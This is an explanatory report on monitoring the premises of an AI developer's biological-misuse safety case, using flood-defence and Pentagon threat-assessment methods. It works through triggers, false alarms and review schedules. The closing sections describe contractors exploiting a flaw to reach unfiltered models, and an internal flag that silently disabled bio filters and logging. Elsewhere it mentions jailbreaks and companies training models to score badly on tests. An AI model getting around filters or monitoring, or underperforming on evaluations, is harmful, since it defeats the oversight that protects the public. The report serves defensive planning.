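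This order of work separates what planners know fairly well from what they can only forecast. If a dike can withstand a rise of 50 cm, a new climate forecast changes when the dike becomes too low, but not the 50 cm limit. Similarly, P1's limit of 40 attempts a year follows from the filter's success rate and the risk the developer accepts, not from forecasts about attackers.

Adaptive Policymaking, which Warren Walker and colleagues proposed in 2001, adds a way to prepare for the tipping point. It builds on RAND's Assumption-Based Planning. Planners track signposts, which correspond to the register's indicators, and set a trigger for each. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe four kinds of response. For P5, the premise about DNA screening, they might be:

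- a defensive action, which protects the plan without changing it, such as paying small suppliers to keep screening;
- a corrective action, which adjusts the plan, such as switching on a stricter filter;
- a capitalising action, which uses an opportunity, such as unblocking more ordinary biology questions once nearly every supplier screens;
- a reassessment, for when assumptions critical to the plan have clearly failed.

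The developer's register is stricter, because every trigger starts a reassessment, which can then lead to any of the other responses.

Haasnoot and colleagues combined triggers with tipping points in a method that has roughly nine steps:

1. Define success with measurable targets, and list the main uncertainties.
2. Compare the present and several possible futures with those targets to find gaps.
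3. List actions that could close the gaps.
4. Estimate each action's "sell-by date", when it will reach its own tipping point, and drop ineffective actions.
5. Join the remaining actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one stops being enough.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways.
7. Add contingency actions, with signposts and triggers.
8. Decide what to do now and what can wait.
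9. Carry out the immediate actions and start monitoring.

Planners draw the pathways like a metro map, in which each action is a line that ends at its tipping point. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would meet them for only about five more years, while A and D would meet them for the whole century. Action C would too, except in one climate scenario. Someone who compared only the next five years would not see why B is a poor choice.

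The dates need only be "roughly right", for example 50 years on average, with a range of 40 to 60. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of water management in the Rhine delta. They estimated that the current plan would meet its objectives for about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten. They called this a first tentative test. It shows that planners can use the method, but not that the method leads to better decisions.

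### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are a real example. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012), which covers flood risk along the tidal Thames, assumes that the sea will rise by 90 cm by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, people and property (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021).

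One of the plan's thresholds is how often the barrier closes. *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021) sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The planned response is to raise the defences upstream by one metre, in two equal phases. The agency could then let higher tides up the river and close the barrier less often.

The Thames Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14, but one stormy winter does not breach a limit set on the average number of closures. The barrier has closed more than 220 times since 1983, or about five times a year. That average is a poor guide to the future because, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will have to close more and more often for everyday high tides as the sea rises. Closures could therefore stay rare for decades and then increase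 steeply. Brand and Haigh helped develop a tool that simulates many possible futures, including changes in tides, storm surges and river flow, and gives a minimum, average and maximum number of closures.

The agency checks the indicators about every five years. The 2021 check found that sea levels in the estuary were rising faster than ever before. The agency added a summary of the 15-year check to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page in August 2026. The first full review of the plan, in 2023, brought the deadline for adapting the upstream defences forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for deciding the barrier's future forward from 2050 to 2040 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). The review kept every option for replacing the barrier open until that decision.

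In *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency expects the chosen option to be in place by 2070. This implies a lead time of 30 years from a decision in 2040, whereas a decision in 2050 would have left only 20.

Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials said that frequent use had sped up wear on the barrier and hindered repairs. The report forecast that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) relays the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. If the report is right, the barrier will reach its closure limit 15 years before the deadline for the upstream defences, and a replacement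 with a 30-year lead time would need a decision between 2020 and 2030.

### What makes a good signal

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, drew on their work for the Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection and freshwater supply. They wanted signals to be:

- measurable, so that someone can observe both the signpost and its trigger value;
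- timely, so that enough time remains to prepare and carry out a response;
- reliable, with few false alarms and few missed ones.

They also wanted signals that would convince decision-makers and fit the way institutions make decisions. A convincing signal can come too late, however. Flood damage is convincing evidence that defences are too weak, but severe floods are so rare that a trend in the damage would appear too late. The Delta Programme can instead watch average river flow, which responds sooner. For the hypothetical developer, a successful biological attack would be the most convincing sign that its safety case was wrong, but also the least timely. The laboratory planning test in P3 substitutes for that sign, as average river flow does for flood damage.

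Indicators close to the cause of a change often give an earlier and clearer signal than indicators of its effects. For P3, the developer could track how much computing power companies use to train open-weight models, although a test score would be a better guide to what a novice could do. Tracking only one cause is also risky. Klijn, de Bruijn and colleagues found in *Assessment of the Netherlands’ Flood Risk Management Policy Under Global Change* that climate change significantly increases Dutch flood risk but economic development increases it more, so someone who tracked only sea level would miss the larger cause.

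Waiting for certainty can take years. In the 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues simulated droughts in a climate that warms by 4°C by 2100. In half of the simulations, a drying trend became statistically significant at the usual 5% level only between about 2025 and 2035. They suggest calling a signal strong if its significance level is below 5%, moderate from 5% to 15%, and weak up to 25%. A weak signal can justify research or preparation, but an expensive, irreversible project usually needs a strong one. When the Delta Programme saw early signs that the sea might rise faster than it had assumed, it commissioned research and left its plan unchanged.

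The programme had not yet started using its monitoring system when the paper appeared, so the paper describes a design but gives little evidence of results. Some of the people involved doubted they needed the system, because the programme already updated its plans every six years. For P3, even six months between reviews could be too long.

### Calculating the trigger

For an indicator that rises towards its tipping point, the rule is:

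trigger = tipping level − (rate of change × lead time) − allowance for error

If the indicator falls towards its tipping point, the developer adds the last two terms instead.

The following figures for P3 are illustrative. The developer's unfiltered model scores 90 on the planning test, so P3's 10-point limit puts the tipping level at 80. Suppose the developer set its trigger some months before it wrote the register, when the best open-weight model scored 50 and scores were rising by 4 points a month. The lead time is four months: half a month to test a new model, one month to decide, and two and a half months to carry out a response involving outside DNA suppliers. The allowance for error is 4 points.

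trigger = 80 − (4 × 4) − 4 = 60

The best open-weight model reaches 60 after 2.5 months and 80 after 7.5 months. The developer has five months between the two, one more than it needs.

| Rise in score per month | Months until 60 | Months until 80 | Months to respond | Trigger the rule would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 15 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 points | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2 | 6 | 4 | 56 |
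| 8 points | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 44 |

If the rate doubles to 8 points a month, a trigger of 60 leaves 2.5 months to respond, six weeks less than needed. The correct trigger would be 44, which is below the developer's starting score of 50, so even an immediate response would come slightly too late.

The developer would also need time to notice the faster rate. After one month, the best model would score 58 instead of 54, a difference within the allowance for error. After two months, the difference would be 8 points, which is harder to dismiss as error, but P3 would then have less than two months left. Calculating the trigger from the fastest plausible rate is therefore safer than using the average.

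The register entry is already past the trigger. It records the best open-weight model as 25 points behind, at a score of 65. At 4 points a month, P3 would fail in 3.75 months, a week before the developer could finish responding. The developer should start its reassessment now instead of waiting for the review on 31 March 2027.

A developer can shorten its lead time, although it can't control how fast other companies' models improve. If it negotiated with DNA suppliers in advance and cut the lead time to two months, the trigger would rise to 68, and a trigger of 60 would be early enough even if scores rose by 8 points a month. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* recommends testing whether an organisation can adapt on time before it adopts a plan. The developer could do this by rehearsing its response to an imaginary model with a score of 60 and timing each step.

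### A pathway of responses for P3

The developer also has to know what it will do when the trigger is reached, and how long that response will be enough. The table sketches a pathway for a safety case that limits absolute risk, because the failure of P3 lowers marginal risk. The scores and times are illustrative.

| Response | Time to put in place | Stops being enough when the best open-weight model scores | Latest score at which to start |
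|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present safety case | None | 80 | Already in place |
| Apply a stricter filter to the developer's own model | 1 month | 80, because attackers can use the free model instead | No useful start |
| Help small DNA suppliers to screen, and rely more on screening in the safety case | 4 months | 92, when free models can help a novice get past the checks | 60 |
| Work with governments to detect outbreaks sooner | 8 months | No point within the range of the test | 56 |

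A stricter filter would do nothing about attackers who had switched to a free model. Managers may still be tempted to choose one because it is quick and entirely under the developer's control.

Although better outbreak detection is needed last, work on it has to start first because it takes eight months. DNA screening stops being enough at a score of 92, so the latest score at which work on detection can start is 92 − (4 × 8) − 4 = 56. The best open-weight model would reach 56 after a month and a half, a month before it reached the trigger for the DNA response. A developer that planned only one response at a time would miss this. P3 therefore needs an earlier trigger of 56, at which the developer at least decides whether to begin work on detection.

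### False alarms

A measurement error or a temporary change can set off a trigger. Suppose a premise has a 5% chance of failing in any quarter, and its indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the quarters when the premise fails and 10% of the quarters when it holds.

In 1,000 such quarters, the premise fails in 50 and the indicator catches 45 of the failures. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 quarters. The share of alarms that are real is

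45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

About one alarm in three is therefore real, even though the indicator is right 90% of the time. Failures are rare, so there are far more quarters in which a false alarm can occur than a real one. If all five premises had indicators like this one, the developer would get almost three alarms a year, about two of them false, and managers might start to ignore the alarms.

Combining two indicators changes the balance. The table assumes that both have the error rates above and that their errors are independent.

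| When the developer raises an alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator reaches its trigger | 45 | 95 | 5 | 32% |
| Both indicators reach their triggers | 40.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Either indicator reaches its trigger | 49.5 | 180.5 | 0.5 | 22% |

Requiring both indicators avoids 85.5 false alarms but misses 4.5 more failures, which is 19 false alarms avoided for each extra failure missed. Accepting either indicator adds 19 false alarms for each extra failure caught. The developer should therefore accept either one if missing a failure would be more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary reassessment, which is very probably true for a safety case about mass-casualty attacks.

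The calculation changes if an alarm directly triggers an expensive step, such as withdrawing the model. The developer could let either indicator start a reassessment but require both before restricting access, consistent with the Dutch work's distinction between weak and strong signals.

Two indicators help less when they share a source of error. If the developer used two versions of the same planning test, a marking error could affect both. Haasnoot and colleagues warn in the 2018 paper that planners who ignore such correlations will be overconfident. More indicators also mean more work. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) lists completeness and parsimony among its criteria, so planners should cover the important changes with as few signposts as possible. The Delta Programme dealt with this by separating the indicators it needed for decisions from those that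 only helped analysts understand them.

### Numbers, events and judgement

A numerical trigger, such as a score of 60, leaves little room for argument once a model reaches it. It works best when the indicator changes gradually and someone can measure it often. An event trigger suits changes with no useful halfway point, such as the repeal of a screening law. It is quick to check, but it covers only events that somebody thought of in advance, and people can dispute whether an event fits the description.

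A judgement trigger lets a group of experts start a reassessment when the evidence as a whole worries them. The Delta Programme gave a similar task to a Signal Group of ten experts in climate, water and the economy, and at first it counted an observed trend as a signal without setting a threshold. Experts can respond to something unexpected, but they can also keep asking for more evidence. The developer could reduce that risk by letting any two members of its group start a reassessment.

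The register can use all of these together. In the table, every figure is illustrative.

| Premise | Numerical trigger | Calculation | Event or judgement that also starts a reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: Number of attempts | 30 a year | 40 − (10 a year × 0.5 years) − 5 | A violent movement publicly calls for biological attacks |
| P2: Need for sustained help | One novice in ten completes the practice tasks after a day of help | None, because the rate of change is unknown | Two of the biologists interviewed withdraw their estimates |
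| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | A score of 60 | 80 − (4 a month × 4 months) − 4 | A company announces a much stronger open-weight model |
| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | A public jailbreak still works after 4 days | 7 − (1 a day × 2 days) − 1 | Someone sells a jailbreak that the developer cannot reproduce |
| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | 89% of orders | 80 + (4 a year × 1.5 years) + 3 | A government drops a screening requirement |

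P5's trigger is only one point below the latest survey result of 90%. The developer needs six months to respond, but it surveys suppliers only once a year, so a fall could go unnoticed for twelve months. If it surveyed them every six months, the lead time would be one year and the trigger would be 87%. More frequent surveys would therefore prevent some false alarms.

For P4, the rate of change is always one day per day, and the lead time is the two days the developer needs to restrict access. The slowest repair so far took four days, so it would just have reached the resulting trigger. P1's numerical trigger looks more precise than it is, so its event trigger will probably matter more.

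### How far the comparison with rising seas holds

Unlike the sea, people change their behaviour when they know it is being measured. A company that knew about the planning test could train its open-weight model to score badly and avoid attention. Attackers could buy DNA from suppliers that the developer never surveys. Private tests and unannounced test orders make this harder, and two unrelated indicators would be harder for a company to manipulate than one.

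Water planners also depend on what other people do. The Delta Programme assumes that the Rhine can carry no more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the Netherlands, because a larger flow would flood land in Germany first. Higher German dikes could make that assumption false. The comparison is only partial, because Germany would not build dikes to evade Dutch monitoring.

Sudden jumps in AI capability are a more serious problem. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal. If one release raised the best open-weight score from 58 to 82, the score would pass P3's trigger and its tipping point on the same day. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that something similar may already have happened in hacking.

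The main problem with the trigger is that nobody can predict the size of the next jump. If the developer thought a 24-point jump plausible and made that its allowance for error, P3's trigger would fall to 80 − 16 − 24 = 40, which open-weight models had passed before the example began. The speed of AI progress is a smaller problem because P3's lead time is also short, at four months, or about half of the 7.5 months until its tipping point. The sea rises slowly, but barriers take so long to build that the Thames plan's 30-year lead time is an even larger share of the 47 years between its 2023 review and 2070.

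In such a case, the developer should act without waiting for a signal. The 2018 paper gives the same advice for flood defences that take a long time to build, where finishing too late would cause great harm. For P3, the developer could start helping DNA suppliers now and keep the trigger as a check on whether that help is enough. The trigger would still warn of gradual progress, which a developer could otherwise overlook because no single release seemed alarming.

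Developers can also move their own thresholds. A company that sets the tipping level, runs the test and profits from the model has a reason to decide that 80 was too cautious. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* describes accepting a change and adjusting the objectives as an often overlooked strategy for adapting to climate change. That can be reasonable when a public authority consults the people who would bear the risk. An AI company that did it privately could make a failed premise true again without reducing the risk to anyone.

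The threshold in P3 can even change without anyone deciding to change it. If the developer releases a new model that scores 100, an open-weight model has to reach 90 to come within 10 points. P3 would then stay true for longer, although open-weight models would be just as dangerous. A safety case that limits absolute risk should therefore use a fixed threshold of 80.

The developer should be able to change thresholds, because better evidence may show that the original level was wrong. Haasnoot and colleagues expect signal values to change as new information becomes available. The developer could allow changes only while the indicator is well short of the trigger, or after completing the reassessment that the old trigger required. It should also keep the old value in the register, with the date and reason for the change. An outside reviewer could then see whether the developer had raised the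 tipping level from 80 to 90 a week after a free model scored 79.

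## How defence programmes keep threat assessments current

Weapons programmes also rely on assumptions about the outside world, such as how far away an enemy radar can detect a new aircraft. Development takes years, during which adversaries keep improving their own weapons and hide what they are doing. The US Department of Defense has a formal system for noticing when such an assumption is about to fail and deciding who must act.

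### From one long report to shared modules

The Pentagon's main threat document used to be the System Threat Assessment Report. It assessed an adversary's ability to neutralise or degrade a system under development, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, records officials' complaints that these reports often ran to several hundred pages, took as long as nine months to produce and arrived when design work was well under way. Officials also said programme managers used them only to meet a documentation requirement. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found that as much as 80% of the material was repetitive and not specific to any programme.

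The replacement is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. Analysts assemble it from a library of modules, each covering one category of threat, such as fighter aircraft, and explain why each module matters to the programme. When they learn something new about foreign fighters, they can update one module instead of many reports. Suppose ten programmes each have a 300-page report, and 240 pages are the same in all ten. Separate reports would total 3,000 pages, while shared modules would reduce that to 840, with 240 common pages and 60 specific to each programme. The drawback is that an error in a module reaches every report that uses it.

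The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes a Threat Steering Group made up of the programme office, testers, an intelligence centre and the programme's own intelligence analyst. The group identifies what the weapon must be able to do, its critical components and the relevant threats. An intelligence production centre then writes the threat report. For major programmes on which the Pentagon's acquisition chief makes the key decisions, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates the report. DIA is part of the same department but is outside the military service that wants the weapon.

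Many smaller programmes get no validated report because the intelligence agencies lack the capacity. The programmes' analysts can write an unvalidated report from existing intelligence, which the guidebook says is often better than nothing. An assumption register could similarly record whether anyone independent has checked each piece of evidence.

Programmes schedule threat assessment updates around their main decisions. Officials approve work on the technology at Milestone A, detailed engineering at Milestone B, and production at Milestone C. GAO explains that programmes should receive intelligence before Milestone A, and that most of it needs checking or updating before B and again before C. Between milestones, analysts can update the modules whenever new information arrives.

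The assessments also have to look ahead, because a weapon that could defeat only today's defences might be obsolete by the time it enters service. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), the governing instruction, requires programmes to plan for the threat at least ten years after the weapon first becomes operational.

### Critical intelligence parameters

The Department of Defense tells its staff to manage all potential threats but to focus on critical intelligence parameters. Each parameter is a threshold in an adversary's capability beyond which the US weapon may no longer do its job, so it resembles a tipping point in the assumption register. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) recommends building these parameters around specific details, such as the number of foreign systems or the thickness of their armour.

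Staff derive the parameters from the weapon's requirements. Under older Department of the Air Force guidance, they first identify which requirements are sensitive to threats. They can then ask what an adversary would need to defeat each one.

Suppose that an aircraft must come within 150 km of an enemy radar, undetected, to launch its missiles. The critical parameter is a detection range of more than 150 km. The best foreign radar now detects the aircraft at 100 km, and this range grows by 10 km a year, so it will reach the limit in five years. If the aircraft enters service in six years, it will be out of date before its first mission. The ten-year rule extends the projection to year 16, ten years after entry into service, when the radar's range would be 260 km. If an upgrade takes three years, the designers have to start it within two years to finish before the radar reaches the limit.

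Staff count a parameter as breached when the adversary's capability exceeds it. To prevent breaches, the Department of Defense wants officials to compare the growth of the threat with the programme's schedule, and to plan and pay for upgrades in advance.

### What must follow a breach

Air Force and Space Force intelligence centres monitor the parameters continuously, review them periodically, warn of breaches in advance if they can, and report any that occur. The programme manager must then convene a Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to the weapon's requirements and design. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, reviews breaches as required and recommends a response. The outcome may be a revised requirement, an upgrade or an entirely new programme.

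This procedure assigns responsibility clearly but allows delay. The Department of Defense sets no deadline for the board to meet, and the Department of the Air Force lets the board discuss a breach at either an annual or a special meeting. If a breach came one month after the annual meeting and nobody called a special one, the board might not discuss it for eleven months. Neither instruction requires the programme to stop in the meantime.

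The Air Force also describes continuous monitoring as "resource dependent". A parameter that nobody has had time to check can look the same as one that is safe. The hypothetical developer can avoid this confusion by recording the date of the last check in its register, even when nothing has changed.

Both instructions predate most of the Pentagon's acquisition reforms of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed the boards and the reporting chain. Anyone copying the procedure would need to check the current rules. DIA keeps its detailed instructions on critical parameters on a secret network, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly it applies them.

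### What the auditors found

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2014) concluded that acquisition programmes were getting adequate intelligence analysis. The officials it interviewed were all satisfied with the products, although some wanted more. Two years later, GAO was told that programme managers made little real use of the main threat report. Both findings could be true, because managers who need a report only to pass a milestone may be satisfied with it even if nobody reads it. A better test of a threat assessment would be which decisions it changed.

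The Department of Defense Inspector General found a problem with the timing of threat assessments. Intelligence can influence a design most at the beginning, but the weapon is then only a concept, so analysts cannot say exactly which threats matter and provide generic assessments instead. By Milestone B they know enough about the weapon to be specific, but major changes are very unlikely by then because they would put the schedule and funding at risk.

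One Navy programme office reduced this problem by working closely with naval intelligence analysts throughout development. The analysts understood what the programme needed, and the programme's staff could point out gaps that the analysts would have missed. Intelligence directors in the services said such close contact was rare, and that contact usually increased around major decisions and reports. The hypothetical developer could involve its threat analysts while engineers are still designing the filter, instead of asking for a report just before release.

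A 2013 directive set up a senior group to oversee the technical intelligence that weapons need, such as the radar signatures of enemy equipment. GAO also found that the group had never met when the Pentagon replaced it in December 2015.

There is less evidence on whether the VOLT report solved the earlier problems. In a pilot, DIA took three months to produce one for a programme to replace a radar surveillance aircraft. An old report could take nine months, but this is a single case, reported by the agency that developed the new system. Some Army and Navy officials thought the new report would be as static as the old one, because DIA had not explained it well. More recently, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reported that its specialists had improved 77 new and emerging threats and targets for weapons tests in the 2025 financial year. That figure measures how much work they did, but not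 whether programmes had an up-to-date picture of their adversaries.

Neither audit reports how many breaches analysts forecast in time, or describes a programme whose threat assumptions went out of date. The closest case is the F-35 fighter, whose sensors need large amounts of data about foreign equipment. When the programme first set out its needs in 2008, their amount and breadth were an unusual challenge for the intelligence centres. Officials told GAO that the resulting shortfall was the main reason they created a new task force in 2015. The F-35 lacked data rather than relying on a false assumption, but the case shows that a programme can demand more intelligence than anyone can supply. A developer that keeps adding indicators to its register could do the same.

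### A critical parameter for P1

P1, the premise about the number of attempts, already has a tipping point of 40 a year and a trigger of 30. The defence system would add someone to check the count and a response that the developer has agreed in advance. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement at risk | No more than two attackers a year get the model's help |
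| Critical parameter | More than 40 serious attempts to make a biological weapon in any 12 months |
| Collector | The developer's threat intelligence team, using police and court records and the groups behind banned accounts |
| Independent validator | A university centre that studies terrorism, with access to the evidence and a fixed fee |
| Early warning | Either the collector or the validator counts 30 attempts |
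| Response to the warning | Begin a reassessment, and pay for and test a stricter filter |
| Response to a breach | Hold a decision meeting within five working days; until it decides, only vetted users can ask advanced biology questions |

The validator should read the original cases as well as the collector's report, and decide for itself which ones meet the register's definition of a serious attempt, which requires evidence of intent and a practical step. Suppose the collector finds 45 suspicious cases and counts 28 of them as serious, while the validator counts 34. The validator's figure is above the early-warning threshold of 30, so the warning applies before the two have settled their disagreement. The validator should also look beyond the 45 for cases the collector missed.

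The developer can work out in advance how strict the new filter has to be. If no more than two attackers a year may get through, the largest acceptable share is

acceptable share = 2 / attempts a year

At 40 attempts, a filter can let through at most 5%, which the present filter just achieves. The limit falls to 4% at 50 attempts and about 3.3% at 60. If the developer expected the number to reach 60, it would need a filter that stops at least 29 in 30.

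The developer would also benefit from planning for a future threat, as the Pentagon does. P1 runs for 15 months, from October 2026 to the end of 2027. If attempts start at 20 a year and the annual rate rises by 10 each year, it will reach 32.5 by the end of P1. Adding 5 for error gives 37.5, which is still below 40. Extending the safety case by six months without changing the filter would raise the figure to 42.5, so the developer should improve the filter before agreeing to an extension, even if the current count is well below the trigger.

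The validator also has to watch for the AI developer undercounting threats, because a growing threat means restricting a profitable product. DIA might instead face exaggeration, since a growing threat can help a weapons programme's supporters justify more money. The Department of the Air Force tells analysts to report biased analysis through their superiors or an ombudsman. An AI developer could similarly let its analysts complain directly to the validator.

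### Where the comparison fails

An AI developer cannot draw on national intelligence agencies as the Pentagon can. P1's collector has only public records and what it can see on its own platform, so its count will miss attempts that a government might know about. A government agency could confirm whether the number had passed 30 without revealing the cases or how it learned of them, but the developer would have to trust an answer it could not check.

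The adversaries are also very different. A foreign state's new radar is a large project whose performance analysts can try to measure, while P1 concerns perhaps 20 people or groups, most of them small, and a new one can form unnoticed. Even a perfect count would give equal weight to a confused individual and a well-funded organisation. Critical parameters fit P3 much better, because an open-weight model is a specific system that the developer can download and test. A parameter such as "An open-weight model scores 80 on the planning test" is close to what a defence analyst would write.

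Defence analysts also work on longer timescales, sometimes estimating threats 30 years ahead because weapons can remain in service for so long, while AI companies release new models within months. If open-weight models trail the developer's model by four months, P3 lasts only 2.4 months, so even a threat report that took three months would arrive too late. For P3, the developer needs short updates after each major release more than it needs a complete report.

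However, an AI developer can change its product much more easily than a weapons programme. After Milestone B, a new threat may require a redesign that the programme cannot afford. The hypothetical developer can apply a stricter filter in about a month, even after release, and can limit access in two days. A late warning is therefore more useful to the developer, at least for premises such as P1, where a stricter filter would help.

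## Reviewing the assumptions and acting on the result

A trigger only starts a reassessment. The developer still has to find out which premises have failed, how that affects the safety case and what to do about it. A premise review does this in six steps:

1. Collect the latest reading for every indicator, with its date.
2. Test each premise against its trigger and its tipping point.
3. Trace each failure, or likely failure, through the safety case.
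4. Choose a response.
5. Record the decision, the reasons for it and any dissent.
6. Set the date of the next review.

### A worked review

The hypothetical developer needs a review in October 2026 because P3 has passed its trigger and P4 has just reached its own. All figures are illustrative.

| Premise | Latest reading | Trigger | Tipping point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: Number of attempts | About 20 a year | 30 | 40 | Holds, as far as anyone can count |
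| P2: Need for sustained help | No test results yet | One novice in ten succeeds after a day of help | Less than three weeks of guidance is enough | Unknown |
| P3: No equally useful unsafeguarded model | A score of 65 | 60 | 80 | Past its trigger |
| P4: Jailbreaks short-lived | Slowest repair took four days | 4 days | 7 days | At its trigger |
| P5: Defenders keep their present level of protection | 90% of orders | 89% | 80% | Holds |

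The review covers all five premises because the failure of one can change how much the others matter. Suppose the safety case limits absolute risk to 5 units of harm a year. Suppose also that by the time P3 fails, free models have raised an attacker's average chance of success from 0.7% to 0.9%, whatever the developer does with its own model. With five lasting attempts a year and 100 units of harm per success, absolute risk is 5 × 100 × 0.009 = 4.5 units a year.

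That is still within the limit, but it leaves much less room for DNA screening to decline. If an attacker's chance of success rises in proportion to the share of unscreened orders, that share can grow only from 10% to 11.1% before absolute risk reaches 5. P5's tipping point has therefore moved from 80% of orders screened to about 89%.

At 4 points a month, P3 will fail in late January 2027. If screening coverage falls by 4 points a year, it will be 88.75% of orders by then, just below the new limit. A reviewer who tested P5 on its own would have seen a margin of ten points and looked no further. The developer should repeat its DNA survey and hold the next review in December instead of waiting until 31 March.

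P4's limit depends on P2, which nobody has tested yet. The review should record P2 as unknown, not as a pass, and prioritize the novice tests.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Example | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | Claim safety only for vetted users, or only until January | Days | Reduces risk only if access changes too |
| Get better evidence | Test novices with AI agents and paid laboratory services | Two months | Risk stays the same in the meantime |
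| Strengthen safeguards | Apply a stricter filter | One month | Does nothing about attackers who use free models |
| Strengthen defenders | Help small DNA suppliers to screen | Four months | Depends on other organisations |
| Restrict access | Let only vetted users ask advanced biology questions | Two days | Obstructs legitimate research |
| Withdraw the model | Take it offline | Two days | Loses all the benefits |

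The most drastic response is not always the most effective. In the example, withdrawing the model would leave absolute risk at 4.5, because attackers would use free models. The developer should instead help DNA suppliers, test P2 and fix jailbreaks faster.

Developers can also combine these responses or apply them to part of a product. When a filter on Claude Fable 5 flags a biology request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer. According to thezvi, Anthropic tried an unreleased system called Model 2 in places with better controls before using it widely inside the company. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but that decision is not necessarily a response to risk. thezvi sees several plausible reasons for it, including that the model may be specialised for internal work.

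Narrowing the claim is the response most open to abuse. For example, the developer could make P3's failure look harmless by replacing a limit on absolute risk with one on marginal risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly protects against this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

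### Acting before the review is finished

Someone must be able to restrict the model while the review is under way. The hypothetical developer could let its head of safeguards do this when a second indicator supports the alarm or when waiting would be dangerous, as with a universal jailbreak that still works. Removing the restriction would require a recorded decision by the whole review group. The restriction is easier to impose than to remove because a week of unnecessary restriction does far less harm than a week in which the model helps an attacker.

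The disruption from false alarms is still worth estimating. If two false alarms a year each led to a restriction lasting five working days, legitimate biologists would lose access to advanced help for two working weeks a year. The developer could reduce this disruption by vetting regular users in advance.

An incident at Anthropic shows how much faster an emergency response can be than a formal review. In April 2026, an outside tip led the company to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which had been available to them for about two weeks without filters to block biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the public account of what it meant for the company's risk assessment came in August.

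### Scheduled and event-driven reviews

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this makes it easier to be thorough, because staff don't have to add very recent changes at short notice. A report may mention later events, but the company does not promise to cover them all.

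With a six-month cycle, a change that happens the day after the coverage date could go unreported for up to seven months, until the next scheduled report. P3 might last only 2.4 months, and even the 30-day gap between the coverage date and the report is about 40% of that time.

Full reviews can become rushed if they are too frequent. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) explains that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A developer can avoid this problem by checking its fastest-changing premises every month and the whole safety case twice a year.

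Event-driven reviews cover some of the changes that occur between scheduled reports. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (a model acting on motives its developer would reject) or automated research. In April 2026, between two scheduled reports, Anthropic published an update on the alignment risk of Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research has since examined that update.

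Both situations concern Anthropic's own models, so the company would not have to publish anything before its next report if someone else released a powerful open-weight model or the number of attackers rose suddenly. The triggers for P1 and P3 in the example register would cover both of these events.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because some failures produce no alarm. If a survey is never repeated, its last result stays above the trigger indefinitely. A fault can also disable the alarm, as one did on the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used.

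### The contractor case

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. It first released models with blocking filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but those filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models during those eleven months, and the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

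The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so the traffic never reached any review mechanism. Anyone looking for misuse afterwards had to search the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. According to the report, many of these vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", the individuals or small groups who might seek known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a vendor could probably have hired such a person before April 2026, for example as a red-teamer, whose job is to try to make a model misbehave.

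The case therefore combined a fault inside the company with a false premise about the outside world.

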